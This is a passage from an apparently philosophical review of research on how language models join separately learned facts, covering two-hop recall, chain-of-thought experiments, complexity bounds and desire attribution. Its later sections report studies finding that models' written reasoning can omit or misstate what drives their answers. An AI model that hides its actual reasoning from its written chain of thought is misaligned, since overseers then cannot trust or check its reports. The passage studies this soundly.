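Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, found evidence of the mismatch in pretrained models (models already trained on a very large body of text) with 7–8 billion parameters. Shi fine-tuned the models on changed facts, such as a person's new citizenship, and then asked two-hop questions, such as who was head of state of that person's country. The models could state the new fact 97–100% of the time but answered only about 30% of the two-hop questions correctly. Many of their wrong answers were the middle term itself, such as "Japan" instead of Japan's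 head of state.

Shi then replaced the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models' internal representation of the phrase for the person's country with the original model's representation of the country's name. This raised accuracy on a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions from 21–28% to 54–55%. When Shi inserted the old country or an unrelated one instead, accuracy was 20% or below. In a separate test on the original model, inserting the right entity helped in the early and middle layers but not in the late ones. The middle term must therefore be available early enough, and in a form that later layers can use.

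Shi's result may also explain why Balesni and colleagues failed when they trained the model to represent the middle term. They trained it toward the representation of a word it was about to output or had just read, while Shi used the representation a name has after several layers have processed it. Training Qwen2.5 toward this target raised its accuracy to 71%, above the 54% it achieved on the same chains with its original facts.

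### What a written step changes

When the model writes "Hay" in a chain of thought, the name enters the next pass at the first layer, so the model can use every layer to find Hay's birthplace. The name also enters in the form the model learned to use. Writing the step therefore solves both the timing problem and the format problem.

Zhang and colleagues got a similar effect without written steps. They built a model whose upper four layers had the same weights as its lower four, and fed the internal result of the first pass back through the network for a second. Because both passes use the same weights, the model can use its usual method to look up facts about the middle term it has just found. It learned to answer all the types of two-hop question in the study, including those the ordinary model could not answer. Writing may therefore not be the only way to return an intermediate result to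 the beginning of the network.

A model can sometimes connect two facts without writing out the intermediate step. Balesni and colleagues found that immediate answers rose above chance when the two invented facts had appeared in the same training document, or when the prompt contained both. They also paired invented facts with real ones. For example, they trained Llama 3 8B on the claim that a fictional woman's favorite programming language was Scala, then asked who created her favorite language. Across 17 such datasets, the model recalled the invented facts almost perfectly and the real ones about 65% of the time, but it immediately answered only about 20% of the questions that required both correctly. If it had always connected the facts it could recall, it would have scored near 65%, so it made roughly a third of the possible connections.

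Balesni and colleagues found this success surprising and did not explain it. The experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests a reason. The second fact in these questions was real, such as who created Scala, and such a fact probably appeared in many contexts during pretraining, including some that required joining it to another fact. The model in the earlier experiment learned the invented facts from a few fixed kinds of question and answer.

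### Reasoning across local clusters

A chain of thought can improve a model's answer even though it adds no new information about the world. In *Why think step by step?*, Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) explain this by the way training text is organized. A document usually covers a few closely related subjects. Pages about France mention that Paris is its capital, and pages about Paris describe its climate, but pages about France rarely describe the climate of Paris. The training data therefore form overlapping clusters of related subjects, and a model can connect distant subjects through the subjects their clusters share.

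If A is what we know, C is what we want to know and B lies between them, then

P(C | A) = Σ_B P(C | B) × P(B | A).

The sum runs over the possible values of B. The formula holds if B screens A off from C, meaning that once we know B, also knowing A doesn't change the probability of C.

Suppose some documents describe where towns are and whether they get snow, while others describe whether towns get snow and whether their shops sell sleds. No document mentions both location and sleds. Snow falls in 90% of northern towns, and shops sell sleds in 80% of snowy towns and 20% of the rest. If location affects sleds only through snow, the probability that a northern town sells sleds is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.74. A reader of these documents who does not think of snow can do little better than guess 0.5.

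Prystawski and colleagues prove a theorem about a simplified version of this situation. It assumes that:

- the variables form a chain in which each depends directly only on the one before, and each has finitely many possible values;
- every training example shows two neighboring variables and nothing else;
- the learner is free to adopt any probability distribution, and finds the one that best balances fitting the data against staying close to uniform probabilities.

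When two distant variables never appear together in the data, the learner's direct estimate for that pair is uniform. For neighboring variables, its estimate lies between the true probability and the uniform one. According to the theorem, if the learner generates all the intermediate variables in order and averages over many such attempts, its estimate for the distant pair has lower bias (the squared difference between the average estimate and the truth) than the direct estimate.

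The towns example shows why even imperfect steps help. Suppose the learner gives 90% weight to each true probability and 10% to a guess of 0.5, and that only 10% of southern towns get snow, which keeps the example symmetrical. The learner then estimates the probability of snow in a northern town as 0.86 instead of 0.9, and the probability of sleds as 0.77 with snow and 0.23 without. Its combined estimate for sleds in a northern town is 0.77 × 0.86 + 0.23 × 0.14, or about 0.69. This is 0.05 below the truth, while a guess of 0.5 is 0.24 below it. But errors accumulate with more steps. Two steps at 90% preserve 81% of the distance between 0.5 and the truth, and ten would preserve only 35%. The theorem guarantees that reasoning beats a direct estimate in these conditions, but the reasoned estimate may still be far from accurate.

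Real text is more complex than a chain of neighboring pairs, and a transformer differs from this ideal learner, so Prystawski and colleagues trained small transformers on more complicated data. They used Bayesian networks, diagrams showing which variables directly influence which others. Each network had 100 variables, each either 0 or 1, and 100 randomly placed links. In each of ten networks, they picked 25 pairs of variables that were not directly linked but carried a lot of information about each other. They held these pairs out of training, so no training example contained both members of a pair.

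A typical training example showed one variable and those within a few links of it, with some left out at random. For comparison, other models saw neighborhoods taken from a different network, so the variables that appeared together did not strongly influence one another. A third set of models saw nearly all the variables at once. Each model then had to estimate one variable in a held-out pair from the other. It either did this directly or first worked through other variables, which were connecting ones supplied by the researchers, ones the model chose itself, or irrelevant ones.

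With the correct neighborhoods, the models' estimates were much more accurate when they wrote their own intermediate steps than when they answered directly, and about as accurate as when the steps were supplied. Irrelevant steps gave no such gain, so a longer answer alone was not enough. The steps a model chose d-separated the pair in 70% of cases, meaning that together they captured all the influence one variable had on the other. With the wrong neighborhoods, they did so in only 34% of cases.

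Models trained on correct neighborhoods produced d-separating steps 70% of the time, but that alone cannot explain the gain. Models that saw nearly all the variables did so 69% of the time, probably because they generated so many variables, yet their steps hardly improved on direct estimates. The models trained on correct neighborhoods did well even in the other 30% of cases, where their steps did not fully separate the pair. A model also needs accurate estimates for the individual links. For pairs seen together in training, the average squared error of direct estimates was about 0.004 with correct neighborhoods, 0.013 with nearly all the variables, and 0.05 or more with the wrong neighborhoods.

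When the locally trained models chose their own intermediate steps, they came very close to the true probabilities after about 120 million tokens of training. A model trained on all the data, including pairs that never appeared together in the local training data, needed more than three times as much training to estimate the probabilities equally well directly.

This explanation fits the experiments of Balesni and colleagues, in which models could combine facts immediately if the facts had appeared in the same training document, but needed a chain of thought if they had not. It uses the organization of the training data to explain which connections a model never learns directly, while the account based on the network's layers explains why the model often cannot construct those connections in a single pass.

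### Learning to join facts without writing

Training can teach a model to combine separately learned facts in a single pass. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small models from scratch on profiles of imaginary people, containing facts such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert", and on questions that combined two, three or four of these facts. With enough training questions, the models reached 100% accuracy on new questions of each type, even though no training text stated an intermediate step.

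The models needed far more training data as the number of hops increased. In the larger of two datasets, with 500 people and 20 relations, three-hop questions took ten times as many training questions as two-hop ones, and four-hop questions took a hundred times as many. Yao and colleagues traced the growth to the number of ways of combining relations, which is 20² for two hops and 20⁴ for four. When they allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions, the model learned four-hop questions from the amount of data it had originally needed for two-hop ones. Teaching shorter questions before longer ones also reduced the need for extra data, but did not remove it. The models found the intermediate people layer by layer, and Yao and colleagues argue theoretically that the number of layers must grow in proportion to the number of hops.

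Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found that this ability may not extend to everything a model knows. They trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with one friend and one enemy. Some people also appeared in texts that combined two facts, while others appeared only in texts that gave one fact at a time. The models could answer up to 99% of single-fact questions. With the best mixture of training texts, the basic model also answered 76% of new questions that required combining two facts about people who had appeared in the combined texts. For the other people, it scored 1–2% on such questions with every mixture, no better than chance.

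The questions in the study by Yao and colleagues were new to the models, but they recombined facts that the models had already practiced joining. In the larger dataset, the 20,000 two-hop training questions used only 2,000 different second facts, so each appeared in about ten questions on average. The questions for the second group in the study by Karmim and colleagues were also new, but there had been no such practice, which would explain why the two results seem to conflict. This matches the finding by Zhang and colleagues that models need practice with the second fact in particular. Practice may not be the only solution, since Shi's method worked without two-hop training questions, though on models that had already learned to use many real facts in pretraining.

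Karmim and colleagues also found that training on texts that named the intermediate person did not by itself teach the models to answer without naming that person. Two-hop accuracy stayed near 2% when the added texts always included the name, but reached 54–71% when they left it out. Both kinds of text contained the right answer, but only the texts without the name required the model to connect the two facts internally.

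Together, these studies show that a model can connect separately learned facts without written steps. A developer could in principle train a model to make any particular kind of connection in one pass. But there are far more combinations of facts than a model could practice, and a chain of thought can connect two facts that the model has never seen combined in one question. In the experiment by Balesni and colleagues, it did so on the 243 held-out sets, although the models had practiced step-by-step answers for the other 450.

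### Divided belief or missing computation

A failed two-hop question can reveal a fragmented belief only if the model knows both facts. A model may answer a question correctly once but get it wrong when the wording changes, so Yu and colleagues required correct answers across several wordings. This removed 15–44% of the cases that would have passed the usual test, which asks each sub-question once. Researchers who rely on the usual test therefore risk mistaking shaky knowledge for a failure to join facts.

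If the model reliably has both facts, its failure can count as fragmentation in Elga and Rayo's sense, because Spielberg's birth year guides its answer when the text names him but not when the text describes him only as the director of *Jaws*. The imaginary machine that ran out of time before reaching the last formula would fail in a similar way, though, because it had too little computation. The experiments help distinguish fragmentation from a shortage of computation.

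Detkov and colleagues' results for facts in the prompt point to a shortage of computation in long chains. A model that fails at six hops despite having every fact it needs has not carried out enough steps to reach the answer. At two hops, the same models answered every question from the prompt but only 37–64% from memory. The number of links cannot explain this difference, because it is the same in both cases. Retrieving a fact from the weights does take some computation, but Shi's trained models joined such facts far more often without any additional layers or tokens. Before training, they had lacked the middle term in a form that would bring up the next fact. This is close to Schwarz's idea that memory may fail to supply information in the form a task requires, and it can reasonably be called fragmentation.

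Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tried to separate the two effects of reasoning more directly. They replaced the chain of thought of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with "Let me think" repeated to the same length. This filler gave the model more computation but no relevant content, and raised its accuracy on one set of factual questions from 21% to 26%. Full reasoning helped more. The model recovered most of the benefit with reasoning switched off when they gave it a short list of related facts from its own earlier reasoning, with statements of the answer removed.

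About 90% of the questions in that set asked for a single fact, like the question about the von Trapp children that stumped Egan's Lucille, so there were usually no separate facts to connect. For such questions, a chain of thought seems to help mainly by supplying cues and partly by adding computation. Multi-step questions did not benefit more than simple ones, although there were too few of them for a precise comparison.

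Yu and colleagues found a three- to fivefold reduction in failures and attribute much of it to computation during generation. But a chain of thought also puts the intermediate facts into the context, where a model can use them more easily, so the reduction does not show whether the model had lacked the computation or the facts in its context.

In either case, the connection exists only in the text. Once the model has written "Spielberg", it can use his birth year for the rest of that conversation, but its weights have not changed, so the facts are unconnected again when a new conversation starts.

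## Where longer reasoning fails to integrate

A two-hop question such as "When was the director of *Jaws* born?" makes clear which facts to look up, but many everyday questions don't. If someone returning a rental car to an agency across the street asks whether to walk or drive, the deciding fact is that the car has to get there too, which the question doesn't state. A chain of thought can connect this fact to the others only if something prompts the system to recall it.

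### Facts that never come up

Watson can solve Moriarty's puzzle by working through it, because everything he needs to think about is in the sentence in front of him. Memory doesn't come with a list of what is relevant. In a note on the philosopher Christopher Cherniak, Elga and Rayo point out that minds like ours need to find relevant memories quickly and can't search all of them, so they have to rely on rules of thumb, which bring up different information in different circumstances.

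Tang (2026), in *BrainBench*, gave eight Claude and GPT models 100 questions that most people would find easy. One asks whether someone whose boat needs repairs should walk or sail to a dock 100 meters along the shore. The models averaged 40% on questions of this kind. Tang argues that they know the boat must be at the dock but fail to use this knowledge, because a short distance usually goes with advice to walk. If Tang is right, the models are like the crossword solver who could spell "dreamt" but didn't think of it.

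Turning on thinking mode raised overall accuracy slightly, from 70.7% to 74.0% for GPT-5.4 and from 77.3% to 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. Tang describes ten runs of each question but also reports 300 responses per model, which would mean three runs. The scores for individual categories are possible with three runs but not with ten. If 300 is right, thinking mode added only nine or ten correct answers per model.

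With thinking off, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 6 points higher when the questions were translated into Chinese, twice the gain from turning thinking on in English. Tang suggests that the Chinese wording may be a better cue because it disrupts some of the model's habitual responses. But the eight models scored 2.6 points lower in Chinese on average, so the gain may be specific to Claude Opus 4.6.

More text should help with this problem only if it introduces something new. To separate length from content, Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, ran 25 models many times on the same math problems. They then paired runs from the same model that followed the same plan, with one run at least 1.5 times as long as the other. Among 13 reasoning models outside the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family, the longer runs were about half a percentage point less accurate on the main set of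 problems. Longer runs were about two points more accurate for the DeepSeek family, and about eight points more accurate on an easier set for Mistral 7B, which is not a reasoning model.

Wang and Reid also had a model label the function of the extra text, without telling it which runs had succeeded. Elaboration and restatement were no more common when only the longer run was right than when only the shorter one was. But checking was more common when only the longer run was right, both in the DeepSeek family and in the other reasoning models.

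In a separate experiment, they padded short chains of thought with fluent text that contained no reasoning. Accuracy stayed close to that of the unpadded short chains in all six models, while fuller reasoning of roughly the same length scored 2–25 points higher than the padded chains. Gekhman and colleagues did get a small improvement from repeating "Let me think", but they used it in place of reasoning, on mostly single-fact questions. Filler may help a model retrieve information when it has written no reasoning, but may add little when the model has already written out the steps.

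These results show that repeating the same reasoning helps little. They leave open whether longer reasoning can reach new information, because Wang and Reid deliberately compared runs that followed the same plan. This excludes runs that abandon their first plan and try another, which are the most likely to bring up a missing fact. Their evidence also comes mostly from mathematics. On a set of commonsense questions, more detailed chains of thought lowered accuracy in two of four model families.

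### Mistakes that carry forward

Watson's steps are always correct in the formal model, but a language model can write a false step. The false step enters the context in the same way as a true one, and later steps can build on it. If each step is right 98% of the time and the model never corrects itself, a chain of ten steps is free of mistakes 82% of the time, but a chain of fifty only 36% of the time.

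In *Measuring beliefs of language models during chain of thought*, Sosis studied how a mistake affects the rest of a chain. Five Qwen1.5 models with up to 14 billion parameters wrote chains of thought for simple arithmetic questions, such as adding 10 to 50, multiplying by 100 and dividing by 50. Sosis cut each chain off after every sentence and had the model continue ten times from each cut. When the original chain had gone wrong, the larger models often reached the right answer from an early cut but usually stayed wrong from a late one.

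According to Sosis, a model restarted from before its mistake can avoid it, while one restarted from after the mistake inherits it. This explanation probably accounts for only part of the pattern. Even when the models restarted from the beginning, they tended to reach the same wrong answer, so some of the questions must have been hard for them regardless of any inherited text.

In *BrainBench*, reasoning may have spoiled some correct answers. Thinking mode lowered GPT-5.4's score by 26.7 points on questions about intuitive physics and by 13.3 points on questions about negation and exceptions. It lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 20 points on questions whose answer depends on what a word or phrase applies to. Tang calls this overthinking and suggests that the models reasoned their way out of correct first intuitions. However, each category has only five questions, each run three times, so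 the drops amount to four, two and three answers out of fifteen, and the two models declined in different categories. Both models improved on questions about social intent, by four and five answers, which is slightly better evidence because the two results agree. Showing that overthinking caused the drops would require finding the wrong turns in the chains of thought.

Checking is the obvious remedy, and the only kind of extra text that Wang and Reid found in successful runs. But a check that starts from the same false premise will confirm the mistake. It has to bring in information from somewhere else, so the problem of cueing arises again.

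### Conflicting beliefs

David Lewis's beliefs about Princeton could not all be true, so joining them meant giving one up. Elga and Rayo's rule never requires this choice, because it spreads only logical truths, which cannot contradict one another. Spreading other information could fail, because an update divides by the probability of the new information. If the row that guides Lewis on Nassau Street gives a probability of 0 to the tracks running north–south, adding that information means dividing by zero, and the rule does not indicate which belief to give up.

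A chain of thought sometimes makes such a conflict explicit. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict, partway through a chain, which of four options the model would finally choose. In one run, DeepSeek-R1 had to give the Python 3 output of a line of code written in the syntax of Python 2, an older version of the language. The probe at first predicted the answer that would be right for Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% after the model had considered every option. At step 38 the model wrote about the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another answer.

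A shorter chain would have ended with the mistake. But such late corrections seem to be uncommon on that question set. When Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95%, the model kept 97% of its accuracy and generated 68% less text.

In other cases a model may settle a conflict without showing how. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) describes an experiment that gave models a document contradicting what they had learned in training. Earlier work had found that models tend to stick to well-known facts and follow the document on obscure ones. In the new experiment, when a model reached opposite decisions on the same question, its written reasoning for the two was 96% as similar as reasoning that led to the same decision, once stock framing phrases were removed. A reader would have little idea why the model had trusted the document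 in one case and its memory in the other.

The similarity score may exaggerate the problem, since two long passages can be alike overall but differ in the one sentence that matters. In models trained to reason, the internal reasoning also varied more with the decision than their explanations to users did. And the conflict was between a document and the model's memory, whereas both of Lewis's beliefs were his own. A closer test would be to train a model on two incompatible claims, each in its own setting, and then ask it a question that depends on both.

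A model might also miss a conflict because it favors the answer it started with. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wan, Jia and Li, 2025) treats a model's answer probabilities before any reasoning as its initial belief. It examines separately how this belief affects the reasoning the model writes and the answer the model draws from that reasoning. The model could leave a conflicting fact out of its reasoning, or include it and then ignore it when answering.

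*Martingale Score* tests for this without needing the right answers. A rational agent that is 70% confident of something should expect its confidence to average 70% after more thought. It might expect an even chance of ending at 90% or at 50%. If it knew that it would almost always end near 90%, it should be near 90% already. Researchers can therefore check, over many questions, whether a model's initial belief predicts which way its confidence will move. If the model consistently becomes more confident in its initial view, that is a sign of entrenchment. In the paper's experiments, models showed more entrenchment with some methods and subjects, including chain-of-thought prompting and forecasting questions.

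Entrenchment in this sense need not be a fault in the reasoning, because good reasoning also tends to strengthen quick answers that are underconfident. But the score predicted accuracy on questions with known answers, which suggests that it measures more than underconfidence in the quick answers.

### Reasoning that the text leaves out

Watson's train of thought is the sequence of sentences he attends to. A model's chain of thought is a different kind of record, because part of the model's inference takes place in its internal activity, which the text may report badly. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, distinguishes three views of reasoning. It may happen mainly in the written steps, it may happen mainly in hidden internal states that the text partly reports, or the additional computation may be what matters, whatever form it takes.

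Wang thinks the evidence favors hidden states. In some studies, researchers could tell from a model's internal activity whether its answer would be right before the model wrote it. In others, they improved a model's reasoning by adjusting a few internal features, without any chain of thought. The amount of computation alone doesn't explain why those particular features matter. Still, Wang presents this view as a default working hypothesis. Asking for a chain of thought changes the text, the internal states and the amount of computation all at once, so most experiments cannot separate their effects. A better test of the written steps would hold the amount of computation fixed, change one intermediate step, and see whether the answer changes.

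The answer also depends on the task. Boppana and colleagues tried to tell partway through a chain what a model would answer, using their probe, forcing the model to answer at once, and having a second model read the text so far. On MMLU-Redux, where most questions call for recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate almost from the start, long before the second model could tell. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 chains, the probe was at least 90% confident of the final answer from beginning to end. In one of these, about the meaning of "New World Order", the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence didn't change.

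On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that often take several steps, all three methods began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured how much faster the probe improved than the reader. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. The contrast was weaker for OpenAI's GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227. The written reasoning therefore seems to contribute more to the answer when a question requires a model to integrate information.

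Experiments on arithmetic support this. When Sosis interrupted the Qwen models 60–80% of the way through a chain and asked for the answer, they did barely better than at the start. Probes were also close to chance until the model had written out the final calculation. Yet all but the smallest model scored above 75% with a chain of thought, and none reached 50% without one. Sosis found little sign that the models held a hidden belief about the answer and updated it while reasoning, though the models were small and had no training in reasoning. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from multi-step arithmetic in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*. Interfering with a model's internal representation of the written steps could change its answer, but once the steps were written, interfering with its representation of the original problem could not.

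Hidden reasoning would not prevent integration, but it would make integration harder for an observer to detect. If two facts jointly guide a model's choice, the model has integrated them whether or not it wrote either of them down. A chain of thought may review every relevant fact without affecting the choice, and a long chain may contain no more thinking than a short one. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, by Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, makes the general point that we can read a text as a record of reasoning only if the model's beliefs change consistently with it. Checking this requires evidence from outside the text, such as the model's behavior when someone interrupts it.

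### What more steps can compute

Even a model that always looked in the right place and never made a mistake would be limited in what it could work out. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves bounds on what an idealized transformer can compute in a given number of written steps, where that number can grow with the length of the input.

| Written steps | What the transformer can compute |
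|---|---|
| None | Only problems that a shallow circuit can solve in parallel. These probably do not include whether a path of one-way links leads from one point in a network to another |
| About log n | Little more, and probably still not the path problem |
| About n | Anything that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can compute by reading the input one symbol at a time |
| About n² | Problems that include the path problem |
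| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

"Probably" in the table marks conjectures that most computer scientists accept but nobody has proved. Polynomial time means a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. The proof shows that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing one token for each of the machine's steps. Conversely, a computer can imitate t steps of the transformer in roughly t² + n² steps, because each new token may depend on all the earlier ones.

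The constructions assume an idealized form of attention and small changes to the usual design. They show that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them.

This is a large increase in power, but it falls far short of logical omniscience. Moriarty's sentence was built from two simple sentences, so Watson could have checked it against the four possible combinations of true and false. A formula built from 100 simple sentences has 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. There are often shortcuts, but nobody knows one that always works in polynomial time. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no such shortcut exists, and no polynomial number of written steps would be enough to recognize every truth of even this simple logic.

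Removing the limit on reasoning length would not be enough either. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reviews results showing that a transformer with an unbounded chain of thought can imitate any Turing machine. But Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no machine can decide, for every argument stated with "all" and "some", whether its conclusion follows. A transformer could eventually confirm each valid argument by searching for a proof, but it would search forever on some invalid ones.

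Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, show that there is also no best budget within polynomial time. Let CoT(r(n)) be the set of yes-or-no problems that some transformer can solve with a number of written steps proportional to r(n). For any reasonable r(n) that is at least n, and any ε greater than 0,

CoT(r(n)) ⊊ CoT(r(n)^(1+ε)).

The symbol ⊊ means that the second set contains everything in the first and something more. For example, if r(n) is n² and ε is 0.01, some problem can be solved in about n^2.02 steps but not in about n² steps.

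The proof begins with a much larger gap. A computer can imitate r steps of a transformer in at most r³ steps, and a transformer can imitate r⁹ steps of a computer by writing r⁹ steps of its own. By a classic theorem, computers can solve more problems in r⁹ steps than in r³, so transformers can solve more with r⁹ steps than with r. To narrow the gap, Le and colleagues suppose that r and r^(1+ε) steps solve the same problems. They then pad the input with meaningless symbols, which makes the same number of steps a smaller power of the input's length. The supposed equality now covers that number of steps, so r^(1+ε) and r^(1+2ε) steps also solve the same problems. Repeating the argument extends the equality to r⁹, which contradicts the first result.

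These theorems are about the hardest cases of a problem, and a particular conclusion may be much easier to reach. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Scott Aaronson retells an example of Stalnaker's. Most people can confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591, for instance by working out 40² − 3², but far fewer could quickly give the prime factors of 1591, although the answer contains the same information. More thinking is enough to factor 1591, since one need only try the twelve primes below 40, but no known method would let an ordinary computer factor a number hundreds of digits long in a reasonable time.

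Aaronson also describes a case in which the choice of steps matters far more than their number. If 1,001 pigeons go into 1,000 holes, at least two must share a hole. Anyone who thinks of counting sees this immediately. But when the claim is written as a logical formula, large classes of algorithms take exponential time to prove it, because they try one arrangement of pigeons after another. A model that reasoned this way could use up any realistic budget on a claim that counting proves in a line or two.

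Aaronson concludes that knowing something often means having a method that answers a range of questions in a reasonable time. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, by Halpern and Pucella, discusses a related approach called algorithmic knowledge. An advantage of this approach is that it can allow abilities to combine without leading to omniscience. In 1965 Alan Cobham listed axioms for efficient computation, including that anyone who can efficiently compute f and g can also efficiently compute f(g(x)). Every function that the axioms count as efficiently computable can still be computed in polynomial time, whereas a chain of obvious entailments from A to Z could lead to any theorem.

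### Whether a conclusion lasts

Watson's conclusion about Moriarty's sentence applies to every row of his table, but a language model with fixed weights keeps a conclusion only while the chain of thought, or some record of it, stays in its context. If the software deletes the chain after each answer, then by the next question in the same conversation the model may have lost any intermediate facts it didn't repeat in its answer.

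One solution is to save the conclusion as text outside the model and insert it into later conversations. Suppose a model works out that Ann's flight lands after the last train and saves a note that she will need a taxi on Friday. A later conversation can use the note as written, and a user can correct or delete it. But the software has to find the note. If it searches for notes about trains when someone asks how Ann is getting home, it may miss this one. A saved mistake also becomes a premise for every conversation that retrieves it.

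The alternative is to train the model on the conclusion, which puts it into the weights. *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek et al., 2024) proposed a way to do this on a large scale. The process starts with seed documents from a trusted source, a user or the model itself. The model writes statements that each document implies or contradicts, then trains on those it judges correct. For example, given the false claim that country music originated in the United Kingdom, it might infer that the UK is famous for country music. Generating such consequences gives the model more chances to detect a conflict with its other beliefs.

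Akyürek and colleagues want the model's beliefs to be both coherent and complete. Coherence means that any two statements to which the model assigns high probability are compatible. Completeness means that if the model assigns high probability to P, and P implies Q, it also assigns high probability to Q. Taken literally, completeness would require the model to believe every consequence of every belief, which the computational limits rule out. In practice, training can cover only the consequences the model derives, and the two-hop experiments by Balesni, Karmim and their colleagues suggest that a model trained on some conclusions does not reliably learn the rest.

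Training can therefore make a conclusion available without a note or a search, but only if someone has thought to derive it, and training is harder to undo than a note, which can simply be deleted. With either method, a conclusion the model has worked out once may still be unavailable for some later choices. A model may connect two beliefs for one answer, for the rest of a conversation, or in later conversations too, and an observer who has seen it do so for one answer cannot assume that the connection will last longer.

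## How joined beliefs change the desire one should attribute

Suppose that a company uses a language model to choose between two suppliers, X at a cost of 80 and Y at a cost of 100. In this invented example, the model prefers to spend less and to avoid polluters, and the utility of each option is

−cost − 100 × w × P(the supplier pollutes).

The number w, which is zero or more, measures how much the model cares about pollution. If w is 0.3, the model would pay up to 30 extra to replace a supplier that certainly pollutes with one that certainly doesn't. In training, the model learned from one text that X belongs to a company called Z, and from another that Z burns coal.

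When the model answers immediately, it doesn't join these facts and gives each supplier a 0.1 probability of polluting. The utility of X is then −80 − 10w and the utility of Y is −100 − 10w. X's utility is higher by 20 whatever w is, so choosing X is no evidence of how much the model cares about pollution.

If a chain of thought joins the two facts, the probability that X pollutes rises to 0.95 and the utility of X falls to −80 − 95w. The model now picks Y exactly when 85w is greater than 20, or when w exceeds 20/85 (about 0.235). If it picks Y at the price gap of 20 but goes back to X when the gap widens to 40, w must also be below 40/85 (about 0.471). Testing price gaps between 20 and 40 would narrow the range further.

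Joining facts doesn't always have this effect. Suppose the model also recalls that a new tax will add 25 to the cost of buying from a company that burns coal. X now costs 105, so the model picks Y even if w is 0, and we again learn nothing about w from the choice. A choice can also become informative without changing. If the model had joined the facts about coal without the tax and still picked X, we would know that w was no more than 0.235. We can learn about w from a choice only if the choice depends on w once the facts are joined.

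### Four outcomes of longer reasoning

Suppose the model picks X when it answers immediately but picks Y, at least sometimes, after reasoning at length. Four things may have happened, and some of them can happen together.

The attributed desire may have become more determinate, since the quick choice fits any value of w and the later one fits only values above 0.235. But whether a desire is determinate depends on everything the model is disposed to do, including choices that nobody has offered it. Suppose the model will immediately pay up to 25.5 extra, and no more, to avoid a supplier whose label says it burns coal. Its dispositions would already fix w at about 0.3. Reasoning would then give an observer another way to learn about the desire without making it more determinate. Reasoning could make the desire more determinate only if the model's quick choices fit more than one value of w even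 when the label stated the relevant facts.

Alternatively, the choice may have changed only because the beliefs did. If we already know from labeled suppliers that w is 0.3, we should expect the model to pick X before it joins the facts and Y afterward. An observer who assumes the model had connected X with coal all along will infer from the first choice that w is below 0.235 and from the second that it is above 0.235, and he will wrongly report that reasoning made the model care more about pollution. Someone would make the same kind of mistake if they used everything the friend believed to explain the trip upstairs in Egan's power cut example.

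The model's values may also change. For instance, w might be 0.1 when the model answers immediately and 0.3 after a chain of thought that dwells on corporate responsibility. At 0.1, the model would pay only 8.5 extra for Y even if it knew about the coal, so joining the facts alone would not change its choice.

Whether a change in a model's behavior counts as a change in its values depends on how we describe the outcomes. Suppose the chain of thought recalls that coal smoke causes lung disease, and the model becomes willing to pay more to avoid the smoke. If we treat smoke as what the model cares about, w has gone up. If we treat health as what it cares about, its values are unchanged and it has joined one more fact to its reasoning. We should therefore check whether a desire rests on a further belief about consequences before concluding that reasoning changed the model's values.

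Finally, the model may join different facts in different runs. Suppose that w is always 0.3, but the model brings up the coal in only 60% of its chains of thought. It will pick Y in those runs and X in the rest, which makes it look indifferent or fickle although its desire never varies. Changing the price can reveal whether the beliefs or the desire vary. When the model joins the facts, it picks Y at any price gap below 25.5, but otherwise it picks X however small the gap is. The share of runs choosing Y stays at 60% until the gap reaches 25.5 and then drops to zero. If the model joined the facts in every run and w varied evenly between 0 and 0.6, the share would decline gradually, from 90% at a gap of 5 to 61% at 20 and 22% at 40. Real choices are noisier than this, but a plateau would still suggest that the beliefs vary between runs, while a gradual decline would suggest that the desire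 does.

Beliefs vary between runs. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had two models, Gemma 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about uncertain cases, such as whether a player in the party game Werewolf was the werewolf. They sampled several chains of thought for each case and asked for a probability several times after each one. About half the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which chain of thought came before. Neither model was among the most capable in the study, so stronger models may vary less.

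### Stating the joined fact

An experimenter can often tell these outcomes apart by putting the joined fact in the prompt, switching reasoning off, and comparing the choices. The prompt might state that X belongs to Z, that Z burns coal, and that X therefore very probably pollutes. It should include the conclusion because a model that answers immediately might not infer it from the other two statements. With a price gap of 20, the choices should be as follows.

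| What longer reasoning does | Reasoning off | Reasoning off, fact stated | Reasoning on | Reasoning on, fact stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joins the facts, with w at 0.3 throughout | X | Y | Y | Y |
| Joins the facts and raises w from 0.1 to 0.3 | X | X | Y | Y |
| Joins the facts in some runs only, with w at 0.3 throughout | X | Y | Sometimes X, sometimes Y | Y |

The top row covers both a desire that has become more determinate and one that was already determinate, because both lead to the same choices here. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to check whether the model's other quick choices had already fixed w.

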